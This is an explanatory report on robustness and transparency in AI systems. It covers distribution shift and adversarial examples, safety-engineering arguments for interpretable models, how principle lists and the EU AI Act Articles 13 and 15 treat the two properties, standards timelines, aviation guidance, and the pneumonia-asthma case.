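# Robustness and Transparency as Requirements for Trustworthy AI

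## What do robustness and transparency mean, and why are they linked?

Robustness and transparency are among the properties that engineers, regulators and researchers most often require before they call an artificial intelligence (AI) system trustworthy. A robust system keeps working acceptably when conditions change, when something breaks, or when somebody tries to make it fail. A system is transparent if people can find out what it is, how its makers tested it, and why it produces the outputs it does. Many lists of AI principles include both properties. They are also linked by an argument from safety engineering that experts can vouch for a system only if they can see how it works.

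Most of these systems are built with machine learning. Developers collect examples rather than writing rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until its outputs fit the examples. A neural network, the dominant kind of model, may have billions of these numbers, called weights, and hardly any of them represents something a person could name.

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, used a model that sorts traffic camera pictures into congested and uncongested roads. Suppose a city buys such a model and lets it adjust the traffic lights.

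### Robustness

Suppose also that the model was trained on pictures taken between May and October. In January, snow covers the road markings and the model starts labelling quiet streets as congested. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A second problem is faults and noise, such as when grit scratches a lens or a failing sensor sends blurred and blocky pictures. A third is deliberate attack. For example, a resident who wants less traffic outside the house could hang a printed pattern in view of the camera, so that the model reports a jam and the lights send cars elsewhere. The resulting picture is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has changed slightly, usually on purpose, in a way that makes the model give a wrong output.

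Similar cases have occurred on real roads. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) mention in *A.I. Robustness* that Tesla's driving software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, and that stickers on the ground fooled its Autopilot.

Not everyone divides the subject this way. After summarising 380 papers, Tocchetti and colleagues called robustness "ill-defined" and found two main branches, adversarial and natural. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on standards for the European Union's AI Act, uses the same two branches and counts noise as a form of distribution shift, whereas *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) defines robustness to shift and robustness to noise separately. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds tool failure to the list of things that can go wrong. The categories also overlap,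 since an attacker can deliberately cause a distribution shift, as *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) points out. It is still useful to distinguish shift, faults and attack because they place different demands on whoever does the checking, since only an attacker searches for the model's weak spots.

So saying only that a system is robust tells us little. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) hold that a robustness claim must specify what has to stay stable, what may change, how far it may change, and how much loss is tolerable. For the camera, a usable claim might be that the share of correct labels drops by no more than five percentage points in fog with visibility of at least 100 metres. Evidence for that claim would apply only to fog. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness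 Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) maintain that results under one type of change do not establish robustness under others. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, reports that even improvements under one kind of shift do not reliably carry over to another.

A rival definition of robustness requires only consistent performance. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) accepts that a model that does very poorly in training and equally poorly in testing is robust. By this definition, a camera that mislabels half the pictures in all weather would count as robust. This is useless to anyone who has to rely on the system, and the safety literature generally requires performance to be acceptable to begin with and to stay that way.

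### Transparency

Under EU law, the company that developed the camera system is its provider, and the city that uses it is the deployer. One example of disclosure is a document in which the provider tells the city where the training pictures came from, how accurate the model was in tests, and in what weather it was not tested. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* recommends that such documents, often called model cards, state the assumptions behind any claim of robustness, the known ways the model fails, and the changes in the data that should trigger a new evaluation.

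To understand a single odd decision, the city needs an explanation, which disclosure does not provide. An explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. In Preece and colleagues' example, the explanation is a saliency map, a copy of the camera picture with the regions that most influenced the label coloured red. LIME, the software that drew the map, hides patches of the picture, records how the output changes, and fits a simple approximation to the results, without examining the inside of the model. This kind of explanation is called post hoc because a separate method produces it after the model is finished, and it may not match how the model works.

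Inspection means examining a model's inner workings. An engineer might search the network for internal features that respond to headlights. Inspection is far less work with an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read its reasoning directly. Such a model might be a short rule that more than thirty vehicles moving slower than walking pace make a jam, and that rule also serves as the explanation.

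"Transparency" is also used loosely. Preece and colleagues reserve it mostly for explanations that draw on a model's inner states, but note that people who work on fairness and accountability use it in its broader everyday sense. Much of the disagreement over whether transparency makes systems safe comes from people having different things in mind, such as showing an expert a model card or showing them a readable rule.

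### Who is looking

Who the people are also matters. Preece and colleagues distinguish six roles, including a system's creators, its operators, the people its decisions affect, and the examiners who audit it. They acknowledge the risk of overgeneralising, but suggest that developers and theorists mainly want to know whether a system is built correctly, while users and ethicists care more about what it does.

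The user of the camera system is the operator in the control room, who can catch obvious mistakes by comparing a label with the picture on the screen. But after a month of dry weather, the operator does not know how well the system works in fog. The city, as deployer, can find out by collecting pictures from its own streets in winter and counting the errors. This is external validation, which means testing a model on data from places or times not used to build it. It requires no knowledge of how the model works internally.

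A traffic engineer is a domain expert, someone who knows the field where the system is used but not necessarily AI. The engineer can judge whether the model's reasons make sense, such as whether headlights should count as a sign of a traffic jam. But knowledge of traffic is not enough to determine whether the saliency map accurately shows those reasons.

An auditor's access to a system determines what they can judge about it. Owotogbe and colleagues describe three levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and observe outputs; white-box access adds the weights and intermediate computations; outside-the-box access may add code, documentation, data and the provider's internal test results. They want every audit to state how restricted access limits its conclusion. The public usually sees only what the provider discloses. Residents can notice that nobody tested the system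 on streets like theirs, and they can report failures the provider did not anticipate, but they cannot verify the published figures.

### The argument from safety engineering

In *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Magdeburg, Nusser (2009) worked on problems such as deciding when a car should fire its airbag, where a wrong decision can kill and is irreversible. Nusser reported that domain experts in such fields distrust machine learning. He shared their concern, arguing that a safety-related application needs "transparent solutions that can be validated by domain experts", even when a model is highly accurate on the available data.

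Testing cannot cover every combination of inputs a model might receive. If a controller has twenty inputs and each can take only ten values, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and testing a million of them every second would take about three million years. Real data cover a tiny fraction of these combinations, and on the rest a model can do almost anything. Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann (2008), in *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*, illustrated this with a support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary between two classes of data. It performed acceptably on the data it had, but its decision flipped in a region with no data, though no data justified the change. This is easy to see on a two-dimensional plot, but nobody can draw such a plot for twenty inputs.

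They addressed this by building the system from models small enough to plot. The method first finds the two or three inputs on which a small model best separates the classes without misclassifying any training example of a "preferred" class. For an airbag, the preferred class might be the situations in which it must not inflate. Examples of the other class that the first model misses go to another small model with its own choice of inputs, and so on. The system gives the non-preferred answer whenever any of its models does. In an artificial test with 100 preferred and 150 other points, the first model missed 53 of the 150, and the second reduced the misses to four.

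Because of the "any part" rule, the system can wrongly fire only where at least one of the drawings has a region wrongly marked "fire". This makes it feasible for an expert to check the drawings one by one. If a region looks wrong, the developers change the settings or pick another small model. Nusser concludes in the abstract that "the correctness of the learned solution can therefore be guaranteed".

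The expert can certify only that the drawings agree with what the expert knows about crashes. The drawings could still be wrong if that knowledge has gaps or a broken sensor is feeding in false readings. Nusser and colleagues also report a limit of the method in their 2008 paper. When they made the other class the preferred one in the same artificial test, no pair of inputs was enough, so they had a small neural network create an additional input by blending two of the original ones. A single small model then worked, with four errors, but one axis of the drawing was no longer a measured quantity. They still consider the result interpretable. That is probably true with two blended inputs, but blending more would likely make the drawings harder to interpret.

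In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser took up the argument in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He quoted Nusser at length and extended the point from airbags to safety-critical AI in general, including a future AI with human-like generality. According to what the post calls "one common view", neural networks and programs that evolve by random variation are mostly opaque, logic-based systems are mostly transparent, and it would be wise to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones less opaque. Transparency also allows methods other than inspection, such as verification, the mathematical proof that a model has a stated property for every input in a stated set.

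Put together from Nusser and Muehlhauser, the argument runs as follows.

1. In a safety-related system a wrong output can do harm that nobody can undo, so people need grounds for trusting the system on inputs that nobody has tried.
2. Testing cannot supply those grounds, since the possible inputs are too many and a model may behave arbitrarily away from the tested ones.
3. If the system is transparent, people can see how it will behave on untried inputs.
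4. Domain experts who see this can tell sound behaviour from unsound.
5. Developers can correct what the experts object to.

*Conclusion:* a safety-related system ought to be transparent, and a transparent system that has passed its experts' examination is robust.

The conclusion contains two claims that depend on different premises. The first, that a system *ought* to be transparent, depends on premise 2, that there is no other way to get the assurance. The second, that an examined system *is* robust, depends on premises 3 and 4. Nusser commits the thesis to both claims by speaking of a guarantee. Muehlhauser more carefully claims that black-box testing gives some confidence and that transparency makes additional checks possible.

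The argument has considerable support. Scientific American describes an early self-driving Humvee, steered by a neural network, that drove well until it approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. Its builder, Pomerleau, grabbed the wheel and later set out to examine the network to learn what had happened. Earlier test drives had gone well and had not revealed the problem. Models easily learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but not in the wider world. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, repeats the standard example of a model that treats grass as a sign of a cow. The camera system could have learned to treat headlights as a sign of congestion if most of the jams in its training pictures happened at dusk. *Machine learning validation challenge*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, makes the general point that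 people who do not know what explains a correlation cannot know what would make it fail.

Three of the premises can be checked against evidence, though. Premise 2 fails if massive testing or a proof can justify trusting a model that nobody understands. Premise 3 can be relied on for a drawing with two axes, which shows the small model's whole behaviour, but much less so for a saliency map, which is an approximation made for one picture. Premise 4 is a claim about people, so researchers can test it by giving experts a faulty model's explanations and counting how many notice the fault. Preece and colleagues worried that an explanation that highlights plausible features may simply confirm what its reader already believes, unless it comes with contrasting cases.

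Muehlhauser also had doubts, chiefly about scale. A logical system of 200 rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another by probability, with 200 variables. It is unclear whether this still holds for 100,000 rules and 100,000 variables. It is also unclear whether "logic-based" is the right category for predicting what people will understand, or how much of their understanding comes from a well-designed interface rather than the system itself. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which consisted of explicit symbolic rules, support some of these doubts. They could print every step of their reasoning, but Preece and colleagues recall that developers found these traces hard to interpret and that human specialists did not recognise the reasoning as similar to their own. They conclude that full technical transparency is realistic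 only for small models, such as shallow decision trees. If so, Nusser's argument holds best for systems of the size Nusser built, and most of today's systems are much larger.

The idea nonetheless has support among people who check AI systems for a living. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners about them in the summer of 2026. The requirements include involving domain experts and affected people, and using a model explainable enough to support the audit. The practitioners strongly supported 41 of the requirements and supported the other two. These findings are professional opinion, and nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the list catch more failures.

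### Reasons to keep the two apart

Nusser wanted transparency as a means to robustness, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky called for each in its own right in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter. They illustrate the need for transparency with a bank whose lending algorithm rejects black applicants although it receives no information about race. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to discover why. If it is a decision tree, an auditor may find that it relies on addresses in poor districts. Even though the algorithm has not broken down or been attacked, the applicants are owed a reason, and an algorithm "transparent to inspection" can supply one.

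Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate robustness with an airport scanner that searches luggage for bombs. The scanner has to withstand people who deliberately look for its flaws, such as a shape that hides a pistol from the software when packed beside it. It makes little difference to the passengers whether anyone can explain how the scanner recognises a pistol, as long as it does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky list robustness and transparency among several properties that society should demand of such algorithms, along with predictability and somebody to hold responsible, and do not derive one from the other. But they were thinking of robustness against manipulation, while Nusser was thinking of robustness to gaps in the data. Transparency might well help with gaps and do nothing against an adversary, so both positions can be right.

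In 2003, Schultz and Cronin, who study models that predict the toxicity of chemicals, plotted several methods by robustness and transparency, and the most robust came out least transparent. By "robust" they meant flexible and useful across a wide variety of problems and data sets. The graph, which Muehlhauser cites, has caused some confusion because the ordinary sense of "robust" would imply that one must choose between a system that holds up and one that people can understand. A flexible method can still produce a camera model that fails in fog. The graph shows a tradeoff between transparency and a method's power and versatility, but it doesn't show whether transparent models hold up better or worse when conditions change.

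Two questions remain. The first is whether transparency establishes robustness, so that if the right people examine a system in the right way, their approval shows that it will keep working reliably. The second is whether transparency and robustness are distinct requirements or partly the same one. Answering either question does not settle the other, because one thing can be the best evidence for another and still be distinct from it, as a thermometer reading is from a fever.

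## Do AI principles and laws treat them as one requirement or two?

Most official lists of AI principles name robustness and transparency separately, and the European Union's AI Act covers them in separate articles. A company can comply with one of those articles and break the other. But the lists draw the boundary between the two properties in different places. The AI Act also links them more closely than most of the lists do, because it requires providers to disclose how robust their systems were in tests.

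### The lists of principles

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One of them, "technical robustness and safety", covers accuracy, reproducible results, fallback plans and resistance to attack. Another, transparency, covers explanation, telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and traceability, which means keeping records good enough to reconstruct how developers built a system and how it arrived at an output.

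The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, published its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) a month later. Its five principles include "transparency and explainability" (1.3) and "robustness, security and safety" (1.4). The recommendation, which is not legally binding, describes the principles as complementary. The British government used nearly the same headings for two of the five principles in its 2023 white paper on AI regulation.

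The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The chapter puts robustness, defined as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, under "valid and reliable" rather than under its own heading, and puts adversarial examples under "secure and resilient". It also splits transparency, with information about a system and its outputs under "accountable and transparent" and explanations under "explainable and interpretable".

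*FUTURE-AI*, a 2025 consensus guideline for medical AI, has six principles, including robustness, explainability and traceability. It includes external validation under another principle, universality.

| List | Robustness | Transparency | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (2019) | Technical robustness and safety | Transparency | Under transparency |
| OECD, before 2024 | Robustness, security and safety | Transparency and explainability | Under robustness |
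| OECD, since 2024 | Robustness, security and safety | Transparency and explainability | Under accountability |
| UK government (2023) | Safety, security and robustness | Appropriate transparency and explainability | No heading of its own |
| NIST (2023) | Valid and reliable; attacks under secure and resilient | Accountable and transparent; explanations separate | Not named; the origin of training data comes under accountable and transparent |
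| *FUTURE-AI* (2025) | Robustness | Explainability; documentation under traceability | A principle of its own |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Article 15 | Article 13 | Article 12, on record-keeping |

The lists agree least on where to put traceability. In 2019 the EU's experts placed it under transparency and the OECD placed it under robustness. In May 2024 the OECD moved it, along with the text on risk management, to accountability, which it considered the most appropriate place. In the AI Act it falls under record-keeping. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) derive the risk of insufficient traceability from Article 12's rule on what a system's logs must capture.

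None of the headings is really mistaken, because the same log can serve several purposes. If the traffic camera brings a junction to a standstill, an engineer can use the log to find the fault, a resident to learn what went wrong, and a court to decide who pays.

The choice of heading can still distort comparisons. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, compare AI rules around the world by matching 74 regulatory requirements to the OECD's principles. When they redid the matching after the revision, the share related to accountability rose by 8 percent, to 32 percent of the total. The share for robustness, security and safety fell by 7 percent, and in Canada by 19 percent. The shares changed because some requirements, mainly duties to assess and manage risk, were matched to different principles. A count of the law on robustness therefore depends on which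 edition of the principles it uses. The British principle on safety, security and robustness still includes risk management, as the OECD's did before 2024.

The EU's experts presented their seven requirements as equally important and mutually supporting. NIST was more specific about how the properties relate. Its diagram places "valid and reliable", which includes robustness, as the base for the other characteristics because NIST considers it necessary for trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the rest because it relates to all of them, including robustness. NIST treats "explainable and interpretable" separately, as an ordinary characteristic that does not span the others.

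In the text around the diagram, NIST treats robustness and transparency as distinct but says that transparency helps people judge robustness. It points out that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or secure. It describes both accurate but opaque systems and inaccurate but transparent ones as undesirable, so it evidently thinks that both kinds exist. But it adds that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system has the qualities people want, especially as the system changes over time.

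This is a weaker claim than Nusser's guarantee. NIST holds only that people who cannot see into a system are at a disadvantage, and cites no experiment measuring that disadvantage. NIST also suggests a different job for experts, who would help evaluate test results and fit the tests to the conditions in which people will use the system, rather than inspect the model. A traffic engineer could do that for the camera without knowing how it works inside, for example by asking why nobody had tested it at dusk.

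The OECD's transparency principle has even less to do with checking robustness. It is meant to help people know roughly what AI systems can and cannot do, notice when they are dealing with one, and understand and challenge outputs that affect them. This is close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of the bank that owes rejected applicants a reason. In its rationale for the principle, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the OECD says that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary data sets. It also warns that requiring explainability may lower a system's performance, because developers may have to reduce the number of variables to what people can understand.

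Nusser made exactly that cut for safety, but the two positions are compatible. The OECD is concerned with performance on complex problems, while Nusser is concerned with behaviour in regions without data. The same small model could perform worse on complex problems yet behave more safely in those regions.

### Two duties in the AI Act

These lists are not legally binding, but the AI Act is. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or AI that assesses credit applications, to make those systems robust and transparent.

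The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the robustness requirement. A high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. The Commission's *Article 13* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, sets out the transparency requirement. Providers must make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply clear and complete instructions for use.

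The AI Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than engineers do. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that in Article 15 "robustness" means protection against unintended causes and "cybersecurity" means protection against deliberate ones. For the traffic camera, snow on the road markings would be a robustness problem and a resident's printed pattern would be a cybersecurity problem. The 2019 guidelines had included resistance to attack in robustness. The Commission separated the two in its first draft of the Act, although one of the Act's introductory passages still uses the older sense. The split also does not match the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act, which covers both accidental and deliberate threats, even though a certificate under that law can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

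Nolte and colleagues also noticed that the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. They infer that the Act is somewhat stricter about accidents than about sabotage, perhaps because a provider has more control over faults than over attackers. A difference of three words is thin evidence for this reading, and no court has yet had a case that would test it.

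The duties of robustness and transparency differ in kind as well as in subject. Article 15 is mainly about how a system behaves, while Article 13 is mainly about what its provider writes down. Schnitzer and colleagues broke Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and had four raters sort them by whether each one dealt directly with a risk specific to AI, prescribed a process, or called for a document. The raters classed 14 of the 16 requirements in Article 13 as documentation, and six of the eight in Article 15 as dealing with AI risks. All four raters were AI engineers or researchers at the same institution, and they agreed least often about what counts as an AI risk. Another group might therefore arrive at somewhat different numbers, but the contrast is large enough that it would remain.

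In this report's terms, Article 13 requires disclosure much more firmly than explanation. Providers must always state how robust a system proved to be, but they must describe its ability to help explain its outputs only "where applicable". The instructions go to the deployer, and neither article requires showing the system to domain experts or the public. Article 15 mentions stakeholders, but their role is to help the Commission encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods.

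Articles 13 and 15 overlap in what they require of the instructions for use. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics there. Article 15 also requires the system to be robust, but the requirement to report how robust it is comes from Article 13(3)(b)(ii). That provision requires the instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them.

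A smaller gap remains because Article 13 mentions metrics only in connection with accuracy, so a provider might try to comply by simply stating that the system is highly robust. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74* is broader and refers to declaring the expected level of "performance metrics" in general. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and is not binding by itself, though Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice gives recitals considerable weight.

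### A worked example: the pedestrian crossing

The congestion camera may not count as high-risk. The Act lists road traffic as a high-risk area, but only covers systems there that are safety components, and the 2026 amendments narrowed that term. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which reproduces the amendments as the European Parliament adopted them, excludes systems whose only purpose is to improve performance or efficiency. So suppose instead that a city wants a camera that watches a pedestrian crossing and keeps the traffic light red for cars while anyone is still on the road.

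Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, serve as an example. Alder tests its camera on 1,000 pictures taken in clear weather and 1,000 taken in falling snow. Fifty pictures in each set show a person on the crossing.

| Weather | People found, of 50 | Empty crossings recognised, of 950 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 48 | 940 | 98.8% |
| Snowfall | 30 | 945 | 97.5% |

Alder prints all of this in its instructions and warns that in snow the camera misses two people in five. It also supplies everything else that Article 13 requires, so the city knows what it is buying. But when it snows, the camera carries on as usual, and the lights may turn green for the cars while somebody is still crossing. Alder could have made the system switch to a long, fixed red phase whenever the picture is poor. Article 15 names backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, and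 Nolte and colleagues interpret an "appropriate" level of robustness as the highest possible given the system's purpose and the state of the art. Alder has therefore very probably broken Article 15, even though it complied with Article 13.

Birch builds in the long red phase, adds a heat sensor, and tests the system through two winters. It protects people about as well in snow as in sunshine. The instructions give the accuracy and the metric, which satisfies Article 15(3), but they omit the winter tests and the fact that Birch ran every test with the camera four metres above the ground, which breaks Article 13. A technician then mounts the city's camera nine metres up a lamp post, where people look much smaller, and the system starts to miss them. The system was robust in the conditions Birch had tested, but the city lost that robustness because nobody had told it what those conditions were.

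So disclosure can help keep a system robust, as well as tell people whether it is. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that deployers have to follow the instructions and monitor how the system performs. A city can do neither properly if the instructions leave out the conditions that matter.

Birch's heat sensor and long red phase also show that the Act does not require anyone to understand a model to make a system robust. The robustness duty applies to the whole system, including its sensors, network connections and whatever takes over when the model fails. For example, a neural network that copes well with fog is of little use if the cable to the traffic light freezes. Nolte and colleagues think providers should assess each component separately and then combine the results.

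Alder's results also show how a provider might disclose robustness and still mislead. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between ordinary and altered data. By this measure, Alder's camera looks very robust, losing only 1.3 percentage points in snow, but the share of people it finds in the same test falls from 96% to 60%. Accuracy barely drops because most of the test pictures show empty crossings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give a similar example of an app advertised as 99.8% accurate at detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could score about as well.

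Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may appear more robust under some accuracy metrics than under others. The Act offers some protection against this by requiring providers to justify their choice of accuracy metrics in the technical documentation and to record there any trade-offs between the Act's requirements, such as giving up some accuracy for robustness. But this documentation is for the authorities, and the city gets only the instructions. In most cases, providers may also assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to examine the system before it goes on sale.

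Less reassuringly, disclosure can also lower the standard of robustness that a system has to meet. According to Recital 74, a system's robustness must be appropriate to its intended purpose, including the conditions of use that the provider itself specifies. If Alder honestly stated in its instructions that the camera is not for use in snow, the camera would have a lower standard to meet.

This tactic has limits. The recital counts sales material as well as instructions, so a brochure showing the camera on a snowy street would undermine Alder's case. Article 13 also requires providers to list the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is easily foreseeable that a city would leave a traffic camera on when it snows. Still, a provider partly sets its own robustness test by what it discloses, and a deployer who reads the instructions carelessly may not notice how much they exclude.

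### How robust is robust enough?

Neither duty applies yet. Most high-risk systems were originally due to comply from August 2026, but, as the law firm Cooley explains, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems that serve as safety components in regulated products such as toys and medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

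The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets only general goals, which harmonised standards are supposed to turn into detailed specifications. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without one, a company has to decide for itself what an "appropriate level" of robustness is, without knowing whether the authorities will agree. The Omnibus cites the delay in preparing standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than legislators expected.

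EU product law often works like this. A good argument for the approach is that a law specifying test procedures for neural networks would soon be out of date. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that it has worked in many traditional industries, but they doubt that it will transfer easily to AI, because the right tests depend so much on how people use a system and which errors they can tolerate. They found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or case law that clarifies what level of accuracy is appropriate. They expect the coming standards to help mostly with procedure, leaving the difficult choices to providers and eventually to enforcement agencies.

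*Lost in Vagueness* makes the same complaint about robustness, using two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer model against six kinds of adversarial attack. In the other, researchers trained a model to find tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and then tested it on American X-rays. Both studies measured how well the model distinguished sick patients from healthy ones before and after the attack or the switch to new X-rays. Neither test can replace the other, so a general standard for "robustness in medical imaging" would have to specify which one a provider needs, or accept either.

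Some of the vagueness comes from the Act itself, which does not define robustness. Nolte and colleagues add that it does not say how much performance may vary and still count as "consistent". Schnitzer and colleagues found that the requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift, although it is one of the most common reasons models fail. Article 15 partly covers shifts that a system causes itself. It requires providers of systems that keep learning after deployment to address feedback loops that could lead to biased outputs. If the congestion camera kept learning after the city installed it, for example, its decisions would send cars down other streets and so change the pictures it learned from.

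When *Lost in Vagueness* appeared in 2025, the only robustness document the EU had adopted was an international technical report on neural networks. The report is an overview and sets no requirements, but it classifies the evidence a provider might use. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops compared with a reference set, formal methods supply mathematical proofs under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. The report therefore recognises expert opinion as one kind of evidence for robustness. A later part of the same series is in preparation, and the ISO/IEC draft mentions that another international standard treats robustness as a component of reliability, much as NIST does.

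The European standards for the Act are still incomplete, although the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. An early plan, shown in a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official portal for quality and standards, already separated robustness from transparency. It put logging, transparency and human oversight in one document and accuracy and robustness in another. The standards bodies have since divided the work further. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) lists separate drafts for logging, transparency and human oversight, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page shows accuracy as a fourth part.

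Robustness is now the fifth part, and it is well behind some of the others. The logging draft (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) went to national members for comment in May 2026, and the German standards body issued the human oversight draft (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) on 7 August. Work on the robustness part started on 4 August 2026, according to its project page (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*). The standard-setters can presumably reuse material from the earlier joint document, but they opened the separate project only sixteen months before the first providers have to comply.

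A standard on quality management did come out in 2026. It can help Alder organise its testing, but Alder cannot use it to decide whether finding 30 out of 50 people in the snow is good enough.

### Separate evidence in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to divide requirements for AI more finely than the AI Act does. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes "learning assurance" from explainability. Learning assurance is evidence that the training data are suitable, that the training process was sound, and that the model will perform adequately on new data within defined operating conditions. It includes evidence that the model stays stable when its inputs vary, so it covers much of what engineers mean by robustness.

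EASA then divides explainability according to who needs it. Developers, certification staff and accident investigators need detailed information about how a model arrives at its results, so that they can find faults before approval or after an incident. Pilots and air traffic controllers need much shorter explanations, at the right moment, to help them decide what to do with an output. For example, an engineer might spend a week studying which parts of camera images influence a hypothetical runway-recognition system, but a pilot on final approach has only a few seconds, so a warning that glare has made the result unreliable would be more useful.

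EASA groups explanations for developers with learning assurance, as part of the technical case that the system is sound, and places explanations for pilots under human factors. This is more precise than any of the general lists. Explanations that help engineers find faults contribute to the evidence that a system will work, as Nusser hoped, alongside tests and checks on the data. Explanations for pilots have another purpose, and a manufacturer with excellent cockpit displays would still have to produce all the evidence required for learning assurance.

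## How can looking inside a model show that it is not robust?

The congestion camera may score well on tests even if it has learned from pictures of jams at dusk to rely on headlights. Developers usually test a model on pictures they set aside from the same collection. Most of the jams in those pictures also happened at dusk, so relying on headlights still gives the right answer. The errors start later, when the camera sees a quiet street at night or a traffic jam at noon.

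Someone who can see what the model relies on may find the problem sooner. If saliency maps repeatedly highlight the headlights, a traffic engineer can predict the failure, because drivers switch on their headlights when it gets dark, whether or not they are moving. The engineer has to see which feature the model uses and know enough about traffic to recognise that relying on it will cause errors. The best-known real example comes from a hospital project with excellent test scores.

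### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana trained a neural network that beat every other method. On one dataset, its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

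A colleague was training a rule-based system on the same patients. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. It learned that a history of asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that people could see that this was odd without medical training. When the team asked the project's doctors, they said that they considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they agreed that the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often send them straight to intensive care. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2018), Caruana said that the asthmatics had almost half the other patients' chance of dying.

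The rule was therefore accurate for past patients, but a hospital that followed it and sent asthmatics home would deny them the intensive care that had kept them alive. Using the model would thus cause a distribution shift. A test on held-out patients could not reveal this danger, because the asthmatics among them had received the same care. External validation would probably have missed it too, since other hospitals presumably treat asthmatics just as urgently. The doctors could foresee the failure because they knew that intensive care explained the pattern.

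The team decided against using the neural network on patients. They assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too, though they had no practical way to check. They could probably have fixed that one problem, for example by retraining the network without asthmatics, but they worried more about similar patterns that the rule-based system had not picked up. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a form that a person could correct by changing one number.

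Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's data sets with a method that was both accurate and readable. It is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

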